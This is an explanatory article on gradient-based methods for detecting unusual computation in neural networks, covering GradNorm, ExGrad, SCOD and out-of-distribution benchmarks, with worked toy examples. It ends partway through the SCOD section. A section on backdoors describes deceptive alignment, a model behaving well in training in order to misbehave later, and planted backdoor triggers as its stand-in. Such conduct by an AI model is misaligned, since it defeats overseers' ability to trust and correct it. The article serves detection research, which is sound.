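# Gradient-based detection of unusual computation inside neural networks

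## Gradients, anomaly scores and the search for unusual computation

Gradient-based anomaly detection is a family of methods for detecting when a neural network has reached an ordinary-looking answer in an unusual way. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, which are called parameters or weights. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and it can produce the same output in more than one way.

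An image classifier can label two pictures "airplane" for different reasons. One picture shows an airplane, and the network responds to the wings. The other contains a small checkerboard pattern, and the network responds to that because someone tampered with its training so that it labels any image with the pattern "airplane". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses this contrast to illustrate the problem. Both pictures get the same label, possibly with the same confidence, so the output alone cannot distinguish them. If the checkerboard picture also shows an airplane, the label is correct, and checking it against the truth will not help either.

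Evidence of unusual computation has to come from inside the network, and most detectors look for it in the intermediate values the network computes. Gradients measure how the result would change if those values, or the weights behind them, were slightly different. It is not yet clear whether gradients can reveal abnormal processing that detectors that use only the values would miss, or whether they can do so reliably enough to be useful.

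### What a gradient measures

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network's output matches a target answer. For classifiers and language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target, so the loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. An activation is a number that a unit in some layer computes while the network processes an input. The parameter gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the activation gradient does the same for each activation.

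Both come out of one procedure, backpropagation, which runs the network forwards to get the loss and then works back from the output layer by layer. For a single weight the result is very simple. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in its chapter *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, gives it as the activation coming into the weight multiplied by the error at the unit the weight feeds. "Error" here means the slope of the loss with respect to that unit's total input. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, write the same rule for a whole matrix of weights W:

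∂L/∂W = xᵀδ

where x is the row of incoming activations and δ the row of errors sent back from the output. Each entry of the gradient is one activation times one error. At the output itself the errors are easy to read off: the network's probability minus 1 for the target answer, and just the probability for every other answer.

A toy classifier makes this concrete. It chooses between "airplane" and "ship", and its last layer has three units.

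| Unit | Activation, winged image | Activation, checkerboard image | Weight to "airplane" | Weight to "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | 0 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Sky | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each image gets a score of 3.2 for "airplane" and 1.0 for "ship", which the usual conversion turns into probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. With "airplane" as the target, the errors are −0.1 and +0.1 for both images. The weight from the wings unit to "airplane" therefore has a gradient of 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2 on the winged image and 0 on the checkerboard image. Raising that weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.002 on the winged image and leave it unchanged on the other. For the checkerboard unit's weight, the reverse is true. The full gradients for the two images have the same length, 0.4, but point in different directions, with a cosine of 0.5 between them, so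 a detector that kept only the length could not distinguish the images.

So far the activations would have worked just as well, since the wings and checkerboard units already differ. The gradient's advantage appears one layer further back, because it also reflects how the rest of the network uses a unit's activation. On the winged image the sky unit is as active as the wings unit. Sending the error back through the weights gives the wings unit an error of −0.1 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.11, and the sky unit an error of −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0. Suppose both units take input from an earlier unit with activation 4 and pass their input on unchanged. The weight from that earlier unit into the wings unit then has a gradient of −0.44, and the weight into the sky unit has a gradient of 0. The two units are equally active, but only the wings unit affects the choice between "airplane" and "ship".

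A gradient gives only local information, though. If the network gave "airplane" a probability of 0.9999, the error would shrink to −0.0001 and every gradient would shrink with it, although the wings would still be the reason for the answer. A gradient near zero can mean that a unit is irrelevant, or that the probability is so close to 1 that small changes to the unit barely affect it.

Detection is more complicated in language models because a prompt contains many tokens (words or fragments of words), each with its own activations at every layer. Katz and colleagues show that the gradient of a weight matrix is therefore a sum of activation-times-error products, one per token. A detector that uses this summed gradient has to pick out the contribution of a two-token trigger from those of all the other tokens in the prompt.

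### The missing label

During training, the target is the correct answer. A detector at work on new inputs does not have the correct answer, and without a target there is no loss and no gradient. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, point out that one could compute a gradient for every possible answer in turn, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of answers. For a language model, which can write any text at all, this is hopeless. Every gradient-based detector therefore has to pick a target, and the choice matters more than one might expect. Here is the toy classifier again, on the winged image:

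| Target | Error at "airplane" | Error at "ship" | Gradient of the wings-to-"airplane" weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Airplane" (the network's own prediction) | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| "Ship" | +0.9 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Uniform (half for each answer) | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

If the network's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the size of the error against its own prediction falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the error against the uniform target grows from 0.4 to 0.49. The gradients change in the same directions as the errors, so a large gradient can be interpreted only if the target is known.

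Huang, Geng and Li (2021) chose the uniform target for their detector GradNorm, presented in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, because it needs no label and takes every possible answer into account. Using the network's own prediction as the target keeps the measurement on the answer the network actually gave, right or wrong. Lyons Keenan and colleagues prefer this target because that is the answer whose origin is in doubt, but the signal is faint whenever the network is confident. With language models, a detector can also use a fixed phrase, such as a word of agreement, as the target for every prompt. That makes gradients comparable across prompts, but they then describe a reply the model might never have given.

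Lee and AlRegib use a deliberately odd target, which they call a confounding label. In their experiments, this label marks an image as belonging to all classes at once. They reason that a network that already has the right features for an image needs only to connect them to the strange label, whereas an unfamiliar image would also require new features and so a larger change to the weights. They support this intuition with experiments but do not prove it.

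### Is this the normal reason?

The general form of the airplane problem comes from Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of keeping AI systems honest and controllable. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting what a model has inferred about the world but does not report.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. If a robber tampered with the cameras, or swapped in a fake between two frames of video, the model would predict the same picture for a different reason.

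Christiano and Xu propose to find an explanation of why the diamond appears on camera across a training set without tampering, and then to check whether that explanation still holds on each new input. More abstractly, let f be the model plus some property of its output, and let D be a training set on which f varies around its average E[f]. For a new input x*, the anomaly is the part of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] that the reasons for the variation on D do not explain. It depends on how f processes x*, which can be abnormal even when x* looks ordinary and normal even when x* looks bizarre.

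ARC acknowledges two difficulties with its plan. The first is that the plan depends on a precise notion of "explanation", which ARC did not have. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and collaborators likewise say that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. They suggest running experiments anyway, on tasks where most people would agree which cases are abnormal. The second difficulty is that abnormal behaviour isn't necessarily bad. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a new defence that stops a robber is also a novel reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and a good detector would flag it along with the tampering.

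### Why experiments use backdoors

The main worry behind this work is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to be free to behave differently later. Researchers have no reliable supply of such models, and even with one they would not know for certain which outputs were deceptive, so they plant backdoors in models instead. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently when the input contains a secret trigger and much as before when it does not. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) compares the backdoored model to the deceptive one, and the trigger to whatever clue a deceptive model would use to recognize that it is no longer in training. Experimenters know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily score a detector, and they can plant backdoors in even very small models.

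The analogy is weakest on the origin of the bad behaviour. An attacker trains a backdoored model on examples of exactly the behaviour that the detector must catch, whereas a deceptive model would emerge from ordinary training and might misbehave for the first time in use. Jenner and collaborators observe that this difference can change which methods make sense. Further training on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, but a deceptive model would already have stayed deceptive through training of that kind. Success against backdoors is better treated as a minimum requirement, because a detector that cannot separate two mechanisms as distinct as wings and a checkerboard is unlikely to separate honest from strategic reasoning.

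Backdoor detection also has a theoretical limit. ARC studied a game in which an attacker builds a backdoored function that differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs, with a trigger drawn at random, and a defender must recognise the trigger when given it as input. A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn functions of that kind, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no defender with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a backdoor this well hidden. Still, the result rules out a general guarantee for any practical detector,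 gradient-based or not, so the evidence for each one has to come from experiments.

### Trusted sets and detection scores

Most of these experiments give the detector a trusted set of examples on which the model is, as far as anyone can tell, working normally. This is a stronger condition than having correct labels, because a correctly labelled image of an airplane with a checkerboard in the corner would still contaminate the set. The detector learns from the trusted set what normal processing looks like, without any labelled anomalies, and gives each new case an anomaly score.

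The absence of labelled anomalies is an important restriction, and not all older work follows it. Lee and AlRegib report near-perfect separation (an AUROC, explained below, of 0.998) between small photographs of everyday objects and pictures of house numbers. But they trained their detector on gradients from both collections, so its training data included the kind of anomaly it was meant to detect.

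Some detectors judge each case as it arrives, and others judge a whole batch together. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, call these online and offline detection. They consider online detection suitable when the first failure could be serious, and offline detection suitable when it is enough to catch more bad behaviour over time. Offline detection can also learn from the unlabelled cases under test, and it is usually easier, partly because anomalies with a common cause tend to resemble one another and form a visible cluster.

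AUROC, one of two recurring measures of success, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. If three normal cases score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalous ones score 3 and 5, the anomalous case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

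FPR95 comes from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. The name is misleading because the "false positives" are false acceptances, not false alarms. FPR95 is therefore a miss rate, and lower is better. The false alarm rate is fixed at 5%, the share of normal inputs that the detector rejects.

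A 5% false-alarm rate is harmless on a benchmark where half the cases are anomalous, but in a deployed system where anomalies are rare, it can make most flags false. Suppose one output in 10,000 has an abnormal cause. Among a million outputs, a detector with a perfect FPR95 of zero would flag all 100 anomalies, but also about 50,000 normal outputs, so only about one flag in 500 would be genuine. AUROC does not reveal this problem either, because it does not depend on how rare anomalies are.

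### Unfamiliar inputs, unreliable answers, abnormal processes

An anomaly detector might be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, unreliable answers or abnormal computation. These don't always occur together, even in ordinary cases, but it is easy to mistake success at detecting one for success at detecting another.

| Case | Unfamiliar input? | Unreliable answer? | Abnormal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
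| Clear picture of an airplane, labelled "airplane" because of its wings | No | No | No |
| Ambiguous picture of a kind common in training | No | Yes | No |
| Dog, labelled "cat" by a network that has never seen dogs | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Airplane with a planted checkerboard, labelled "airplane" because of the checkerboard | Barely | No | Yes |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues for distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from unreliable answers. Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors treat a network's uncertainty as a sign that the input is strange. But an ambiguous picture from the training distribution also produces uncertainty, and a strange picture can produce a confident answer. Other detectors measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data, which fails when training never required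 the network to learn the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Such detectors often do well on benchmarks, and Li and colleagues grant that the detectors sometimes get reasonable results. But the researchers argue that part of the error is irreducible, because no score can recover information that is missing from the activations. They trained a classifier directly on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. On the harder image collections, even that classifier could not separate the two cleanly.

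The dog also illustrates the difference between an unfamiliar input and an abnormal process. The network probably labels it "cat" the same way it labels actual cats, by detecting fur, ears and a muzzle. The answer is wrong but the mechanism is the usual one, so a detector of abnormal mechanisms should not flag it. The network labels the checkerboard airplane correctly but through an unusual mechanism, so that detector should flag it, while a detector of wrong answers should not. Good results on unfamiliar images are therefore weak evidence that a method can find backdoors, and even weaker evidence that it can find deception.

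The limit that Li and colleagues describe also applies to gradients, at least in the last layer. There the gradient is the product of the incoming activations and the output error, and for fixed weights and a fixed target, the output error depends only on those activations. So if a dog and a cat produce the same activations in the last layer, they also produce the same gradient there. Earlier layers may still hold a difference that the last layer has discarded, and a gradient with respect to their weights can detect it.

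## GradNorm and the size of the gradient on unfamiliar images

The simplest way to use a gradient is to measure its size. This reduces millions of slopes to a single number, which can serve as an anomaly score once we know whether a high or low value is suspicious. In work on image classifiers, Lee and AlRegib expected unfamiliar images to produce larger gradients than familiar ones, while Huang and colleagues expected smaller ones. Each group published experiments that supported its prediction.

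### Two predictions and two targets

During training, the optimizer changes the weights a lot when the network's answer is far from the target, and only a little once the network has learned the example. Lee and AlRegib therefore treat the size of the gradient as a sign of how much the network would have to change to fit an image. A fully trained network should need little change for an image that resembles its training data.

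Lee and AlRegib use the confounding label, which assigns an image to every class at once, as their target. Softmax, the usual way to convert raw scores to probabilities, cannot give every class a probability of 1 because its probabilities must add up to 1. They instead convert each raw score separately into a probability between 0 and 1, and every class whose probability is below 1 adds to the loss. They send this loss back through the whole network and record the squared length of the gradient for each layer's weights and biases, which gives a short list of values for each image.

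A first test used a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and compared its gradients on new digits, photographs of objects and scenes, and pictures of house numbers. The gradients were small for the new digits and much larger for the other images, though the difference was clearer in some layers than in others. The loss values for the two groups overlapped, so the gradients held information that the loss alone did not.

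*Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) applied the same method to adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. The manipulated images again produced larger gradients, while activation sizes differed much less. A small detector trained on the gradients reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.98 on one type of network, depending on the attack, but it learned from labelled examples of manipulated images. The result is also weak evidence about backdoor triggers, because these attacks alter only the image, while a backdoor also alters the network.

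Huang and colleagues expect the gradient to be smaller on unfamiliar images, rather than larger, because GradNorm uses a uniform target. A network is usually confident about a familiar image, so its probabilities are far from uniform and the gradient toward the target is large. On an unfamiliar image, the probabilities tend to be flatter already, so the gradient is smaller.

The choice of target explains much of the conflict. When Huang and colleagues replaced the uniform target with the network's own prediction, familiar images had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, as Lee and AlRegib's reasoning would suggest, since training had already reduced the loss on such answers. But the gradient sizes of the two groups overlapped heavily. On SUN, a collection of scenes, FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses) was 48 percentage points lower with the uniform target than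 with the network's prediction.

Unlike the output errors against a uniform target, the errors against the confounding label depend on the absolute level of the raw scores. Suppose a network with three classes gives raw scores of 2, −1 and −1. Adding 3 to each score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the errors against a uniform target stay the same. The errors against the confounding label shrink from a total of 1.58 to 0.25 (before averaging over the classes). "Larger gradient" and "smaller gradient" therefore refer to different quantities.

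### From the gradient to a formula

GradNorm scores an image in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the activations that enter the last layer, called features (h₁ to hₘ), and the output probabilities (p₁ to p_C, for C classes).
2. Compute the loss against a target that gives every class a probability of 1/C.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights of the last layer.
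4. Add up the absolute values of all the entries in the gradient. A low total marks the image as unfamiliar.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L = −(1/C) Σⱼ log pⱼ − log C

If fⱼ is the raw score for class j, softmax gives log pⱼ = fⱼ − log Σₖ exp(fₖ). Substituting this into the loss gives

L = log Σₖ exp(fₖ) − (1/C) Σⱼ fⱼ − log C

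The slope of L with respect to fⱼ is pⱼ − 1/C, which is the error at output j. The weight from feature i to class j has hᵢ coming into it, so its gradient is hᵢ(pⱼ − 1/C), one activation times one error. The absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values, so the sum over all the weights splits into two factors:

S = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|)

The first factor is the total size of the features, and the second is the total distance of the probabilities from uniform. Huang and colleagues derived this form and presented it as a strength, because the score combines information from the features and the output. But it also means there is no need to compute the gradient, since multiplying the two factors from an ordinary forward pass gives exactly the same score.

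Often, only the top class has a probability above 1/C. The second factor then equals twice the gap between that probability and 1/C, so GradNorm is the size of the features multiplied by a simple measure of confidence.

The table below applies the formula to three inputs to a three-class classifier. The last column shows the size of the gradient when the network's own prediction is the target, calculated as 2 × (feature size) × (1 − top probability).

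| Input | Feature size | Probabilities | GradNorm score | Gradient size, own prediction as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, familiar | 3 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.40 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Contains a backdoor trigger | 3 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.94 | 0.06 |

For the familiar image, the second factor is 0.567 + 0.283 + 0.283 = 1.133, and multiplying by 3 gives a score of 3.4. The unfamiliar image scores lower because its features are smaller and its probabilities are flatter. When the target is the network's own prediction, large features increase the gradient but high confidence reduces it, which probably contributed to the overlap that Huang and colleagues saw.

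The third row is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. If a trigger makes the network very confident without changing the size of the features, GradNorm ranks the triggered input as more normal than the clean one. Changing the target to the network's own prediction doesn't help, because the triggered input then has the smallest gradient of the three, and with that target a small gradient indicates a normal input. GradNorm would flag the triggered input only if the trigger also shrank the features. At this level of confidence, their size would have to fall below about 2.6 for the triggered input to score lower than the clean one.

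The toy classifier from the previous section has the same problem even without extra confidence. The winged image and the checkerboard image both have a feature size of 4 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so GradNorm gives both a score of 3.2. The score doesn't depend on whether the wings or the checkerboard produced the answer. Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on unfamiliar images, not on backdoors.

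### The ImageNet tests

Their main experiment used a large image classifier, a ResNetv2-101, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from four collections whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet's: 10,000 pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist, 10,000 scenes each from SUN and Places, and 5,640 pictures of textures. All the detectors worked on the same finished network. These are the averages over the four collections:

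| Detector | What it measures | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Last-layer gradient | 54.7% | 0.863 |
| Energy | Overall level of the raw scores | 71.0% | 0.827 |
| ODIN | Top probability after rescaling the raw scores | 73.0% | 0.826 |
| Maximum probability | Top probability | 77.0% | 0.793 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance of the features from those of the training classes | 81.7% | 0.620 |

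GradNorm beat the next best detector by 16 points in FPR95, but it still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images. It also led on a second architecture, DenseNet-121, with an FPR95 of 41.0% against 51.3% for energy, although their AUROCs were close (0.881 and 0.873).

Huang and colleagues then tested variations of the method. On the original network, the size of the features alone gave an AUROC of 0.747 and the distance from uniform alone gave 0.817, both lower than the product of the two. Summing the absolute values of the gradient worked much better than taking its ordinary length, which reduced the AUROC to 0.790. Larger networks did worse. In that comparison, tripling the width of the main network lowered the AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.79.

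GradNorm's performance depended on which layers the gradients came from. Gradients from the first block of the network gave an AUROC of 0.764, those from the fourth and last block gave 0.851, and those from the whole network gave 0.811. The last layer on its own was best, at 0.863. Gradients there take almost no computation, but the formula shows that this is also the only layer where the score can be calculated without a gradient.

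### Does the gradient contribute anything?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) followed up on this in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* by comparing several gradient scores with scores that used only the output probabilities. They used existing classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). For each classifier, the other two collections served as the unfamiliar images, which gave six pairs.

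One of the gradient scores was their own invention, ExGrad. It takes each possible answer as the target in turn, measures the size of the gradient, and averages the results, giving each answer the weight that the network assigns to it. In the last layer, this also reduces to a simple formula. With answer k as the target, the error at k has size 1 − pₖ and the errors at the other outputs add up to the same amount, so the size of the gradient is 2(1 − pₖ) times the size of the features. Averaging gives

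ExGrad = 2 × (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

The last sum is zero when the network is certain and greatest when the probabilities are uniform, so a high ExGrad score marks an image as unfamiliar, whereas in GradNorm a low score does. In the worked example, ExGrad gives 1.11 for the familiar image, 1.86 for the unfamiliar one and 0.12 for the triggered one, so the triggered input again looks the most normal.

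These are the average AUROCs over the six pairs. BatchGrad, explained below, was a test of Lee and AlRegib's reasoning.

| Score | Gradient of last layer | Gradient of all layers | No gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.892 | – |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.926 | – |
| BatchGrad | 0.925 | 0.787 | – |
| GradNorm's output term alone | – | – | 0.935 |
| ExGrad's output term alone | – | – | 0.933 |

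The two best scores in the comparison used no gradients. The averages were close, and results varied considerably from pair to pair. Still, GradNorm's output term beat the full last-layer score on five of the six pairs. The exception was the CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, where GradNorm reached 0.995 and its output term 0.948.

On ImageNet, with the same kind of network and the same four collections that Huang and colleagues used, the output term alone scored 0.816 and GradNorm scored 0.864, so the size of the features does help there. But multiplying the feature size by the energy score, which also requires no gradient, gave 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four collections. ExGrad scored only 0.694, which Igoe and colleagues could not explain. They raised the energy version's score to 0.917 by measuring feature size differently, but they chose that measure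 using the test images and acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

Igoe and colleagues also challenged the idea that a large gradient reveals missing features. If it did, the earlier layers, where most features form, should add useful information, but they added little or nothing for GradNorm and ExGrad. A single image is a poor test of this idea, though, because the network can fit one image to almost any label without learning anything general about images. Igoe and colleagues therefore designed BatchGrad, which adds one correctly labelled training image from each class to the loss. The gradient then reflects how hard it is to fit the new image while still classifying the others. If missing features were the explanation, using all the layers should help, but it lowered the average AUROC from 0.925 to 0.787.

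The drop in the average came entirely from the CIFAR-10 classifier, where the all-layer version of BatchGrad scored 0.505 and 0.502, no better than guessing. On the four pairs that used the digit and house-number classifiers, the two versions were never more than 0.025 apart. Something peculiar to the CIFAR-10 network could explain the drop, so although the experiment doesn't support the missing-features idea, it is weaker evidence against it than the averages make it seem.

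### What the critique leaves open

For the last layer, GradNorm's formula depends only on the features and the probabilities, so backpropagation cannot add information to the score. The claim that scores of this kind need gradients is therefore wrong. In the experiments, other combinations of the features and probabilities also worked better than the product GradNorm computes.

The case against deeper layers is less complete because it rests on a limited set of networks and on scores that combine all the layers into one total. Lee and AlRegib's detector keeps a separate gradient size for each layer's parameters, so it could detect a pattern across layers that is lost in a total. It also uses the confounding label, although Igoe and colleagues describe its loss as the same uniform-target loss that GradNorm uses. Huang and colleagues tested a version of that detector on ImageNet, with random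 noise in place of labelled unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.863 for GradNorm, but it did better on textures, with 0.842 against 0.811. Random noise may be a poor substitute for real unfamiliar images, so this comparison doesn't settle how much information the layer-by-layer sizes contain.

More importantly, all these scores measure only the gradient's size, so they discard the difference in direction between the toy classifier's two gradients. Igoe and colleagues therefore accept that gradients may contain useful information, and argue only that the existing methods extracted none that couldn't be obtained more easily. Detectors that keep the gradient's direction, such as SCOD, need separate tests.

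### GradNorm on later benchmarks

GradNorm's lead on ImageNet did not last. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran a large set of detectors under common rules, with separate images for tuning and for testing. They divided the unfamiliar images into "near" collections, which are hard to distinguish from the familiar ones, and "far" collections, which are easier. This table compares GradNorm's AUROC with that of the maximum probability, the simplest baseline:

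| Familiar images | GradNorm, near | GradNorm, far | Maximum probability, near | Maximum probability, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.691 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.728 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.730 | 0.903 | 0.760 | 0.852 |

GradNorm beat the baseline in only one of the eight comparisons, on far images with the full ImageNet. This setting is also the closest to the one where Huang and colleagues first reported its success. Even there, ASH, which trims and rescales the features before scoring them, did better, reaching 0.957.

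The CIFAR-10 result is especially odd because Huang and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 0.931 for GradNorm on that dataset. Three of their four sets of unfamiliar images also appear in the far group that Zhang and colleagues used. However, Huang's group tested a ResNet-20 and Zhang's group tested a ResNet-18.

GradNorm's poor results on the ResNet-18 probably came from the size of the features, one of the two factors in its formula. The other factor, the distance from uniform, usually ranks images much as the maximum probability does when there are ten classes, and the maximum probability worked well on that network. If unfamiliar images happened to produce larger features than familiar ones, multiplying by the size of the features would cancel out the useful signal. Nothing in the way classifiers learn guarantees that familiar images have the larger features.

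Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) also found, in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, that GradNorm's performance depends heavily on the network. They tested 21 detectors on eight collections of unfamiliar images, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They list GradNorm, the only gradient-based detector, among the weaker performers. Its results were at or near their best on the network trained with the original, plain recipe. They suspect that GradNorm and several other detectors are too closely suited to plainly trained networks, because researchers probably developed them on such networks.

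Across the whole study, the match between detector and training recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either one alone. Some modern recipes discourage overconfidence, for example by blending training images together. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong versions compress the features and narrow the range of the top raw scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Both of GradNorm's factors depend on quantities like these.

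The critique of GradNorm does not extend to every method that computes a gradient. *GROOD* (2023), a later detector that uses gradients and an artificial reference point for unfamiliar images, reports AUROCs of 0.789 on near and 0.948 on far images for ImageNet, well above GradNorm and roughly level with ASH.

Recent comparisons do not always include GradNorm. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show something outside its thousand classes. It tested 21 detectors, not including GradNorm, on eight classifiers. The best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold.

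On six of the eight classifiers, the best detector was a refined form of the Mahalanobis distance, the method that came last in Huang and colleagues' table. The refinement rescales every image's features to the same length before measuring distances, which removes most of the information about feature size that GradNorm relies on.

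## SCOD and uncertainty from the direction of the gradient

In the toy classifier, GradNorm gives the winged and checkerboard images the same score, although their gradients point in different directions. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) presented SCOD, a detector that uses the direction. SCOD gives an input a high score if the network's answer is sensitive to changes in the weights that would hardly affect the answers on the training data. The argument for this score comes from Bayesian statistics.

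### Many weights fit the same data

Training produces one setting of the weights, but in a large network many other settings would fit the training data about equally well. If they all give the same answer to a new input, the training data has effectively settled that answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on which setting training happened to reach. The resulting uncertainty is called epistemic, and it comes from a lack of data. Uncertainty about an ambiguous picture is different, because it remains however much data the network has seen.

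In the Bayesian approach, each setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network with millions of weights. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*.

Let J(w) be the total training loss plus a penalty on large weights, which represents the prior belief that they are unlikely. The probability of w is then proportional to exp(−J(w)). At a minimum the slope of J is zero, so for a small change d in the weights

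J(w* + d) ≈ J(w*) + ½ dᵀHd

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply J curves in each direction. Putting this expression into exp(−J) gives a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. In a sharply curved direction, a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, so the plausible weights lie closer together than they do in a flat direction.

Now let f be one of the network's outputs for a new input, such as a raw score, and let g be the gradient of f (not of the loss) with respect to the weights. To first order, f changes by gᵀd, so its variance across the plausible weights is

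Var(f) ≈ gᵀH⁻¹g

Suppose a network has two weights, and the curvature is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Both values include damping, a small amount of curvature that the penalty adds in every direction. Without damping, the variance would be infinite in any direction that the data did not constrain.

| Gradient | Length | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
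| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.64 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 |

The first three gradients have the same length, but their variances differ by up to a factor of 100. The last is ten times as long as the second and has the same variance.

### How SCOD computes its score

For a classifier, SCOD measures how much the whole set of output probabilities would change, using a matrix called the Fisher information. To build it for an input x, take each possible answer y as the target in turn and compute the gradient g_y of its log-probability. Then average the products g_y g_yᵀ, giving each answer the weight that the network assigns to it:

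F(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) g_y g_yᵀ

For a small change d in the weights, dᵀF(x)d is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. The calculation doesn't need the true label, because it uses every possible answer as a target.

Averaging F(x) over the M training inputs gives a matrix F_D, and M × F_D approximates the Hessian of the training loss when the network is well trained. It requires only first derivatives and, unlike the Hessian, never gives a negative curvature. The score is

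Unc(x) = Tr(F(x)Σ), with Σ = ½(M F_D + I/(2ε²))⁻¹

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how far the weights could plausibly vary before training. The score equals the average of g_yᵀΣg_y over the possible answers, which is the variance formula again.

The difficulty is the size of F_D. One of the networks that Sharma and colleagues tested has about 7 million weights, so the full matrix would have about 48 trillion entries. SCOD avoids storing it:

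1. Go through the training data once. For each input, run one backward pass per output, multiply the resulting Fisher matrix by random matrices to compress it, and add the result to a running total called the sketch.
2. Extract from the sketch the k directions in which the training data produces the most curvature. In the experiments k was between 7 and 100.
3. For a new input, compute the same kind of gradients and add up their squared lengths.
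4. Subtract the part that lies along the k directions, in full where the curvature is high and only partly where it is lower.

The remainder is the input's sensitivity to changes that the training data does not rule out. Using only k directions can make the score too high but, apart from errors in the sketch itself, never too low.

### The toy classifier again

SCOD can distinguish the toy classifier's two images. The table applies the formula to the last layer, with ε = 1 and sketches built from 1,000 images each. The clean sketch uses only copies of the winged image, while the contaminated sketch includes ten checkerboard images.

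| Image | Sketch | SCOD score | GradNorm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winged | Clean | 0.0005 | 3.2 |
| Checkerboard | Clean | 1.08 | 3.2 |
| Checkerboard | Contaminated | 0.05 | 3.2 |

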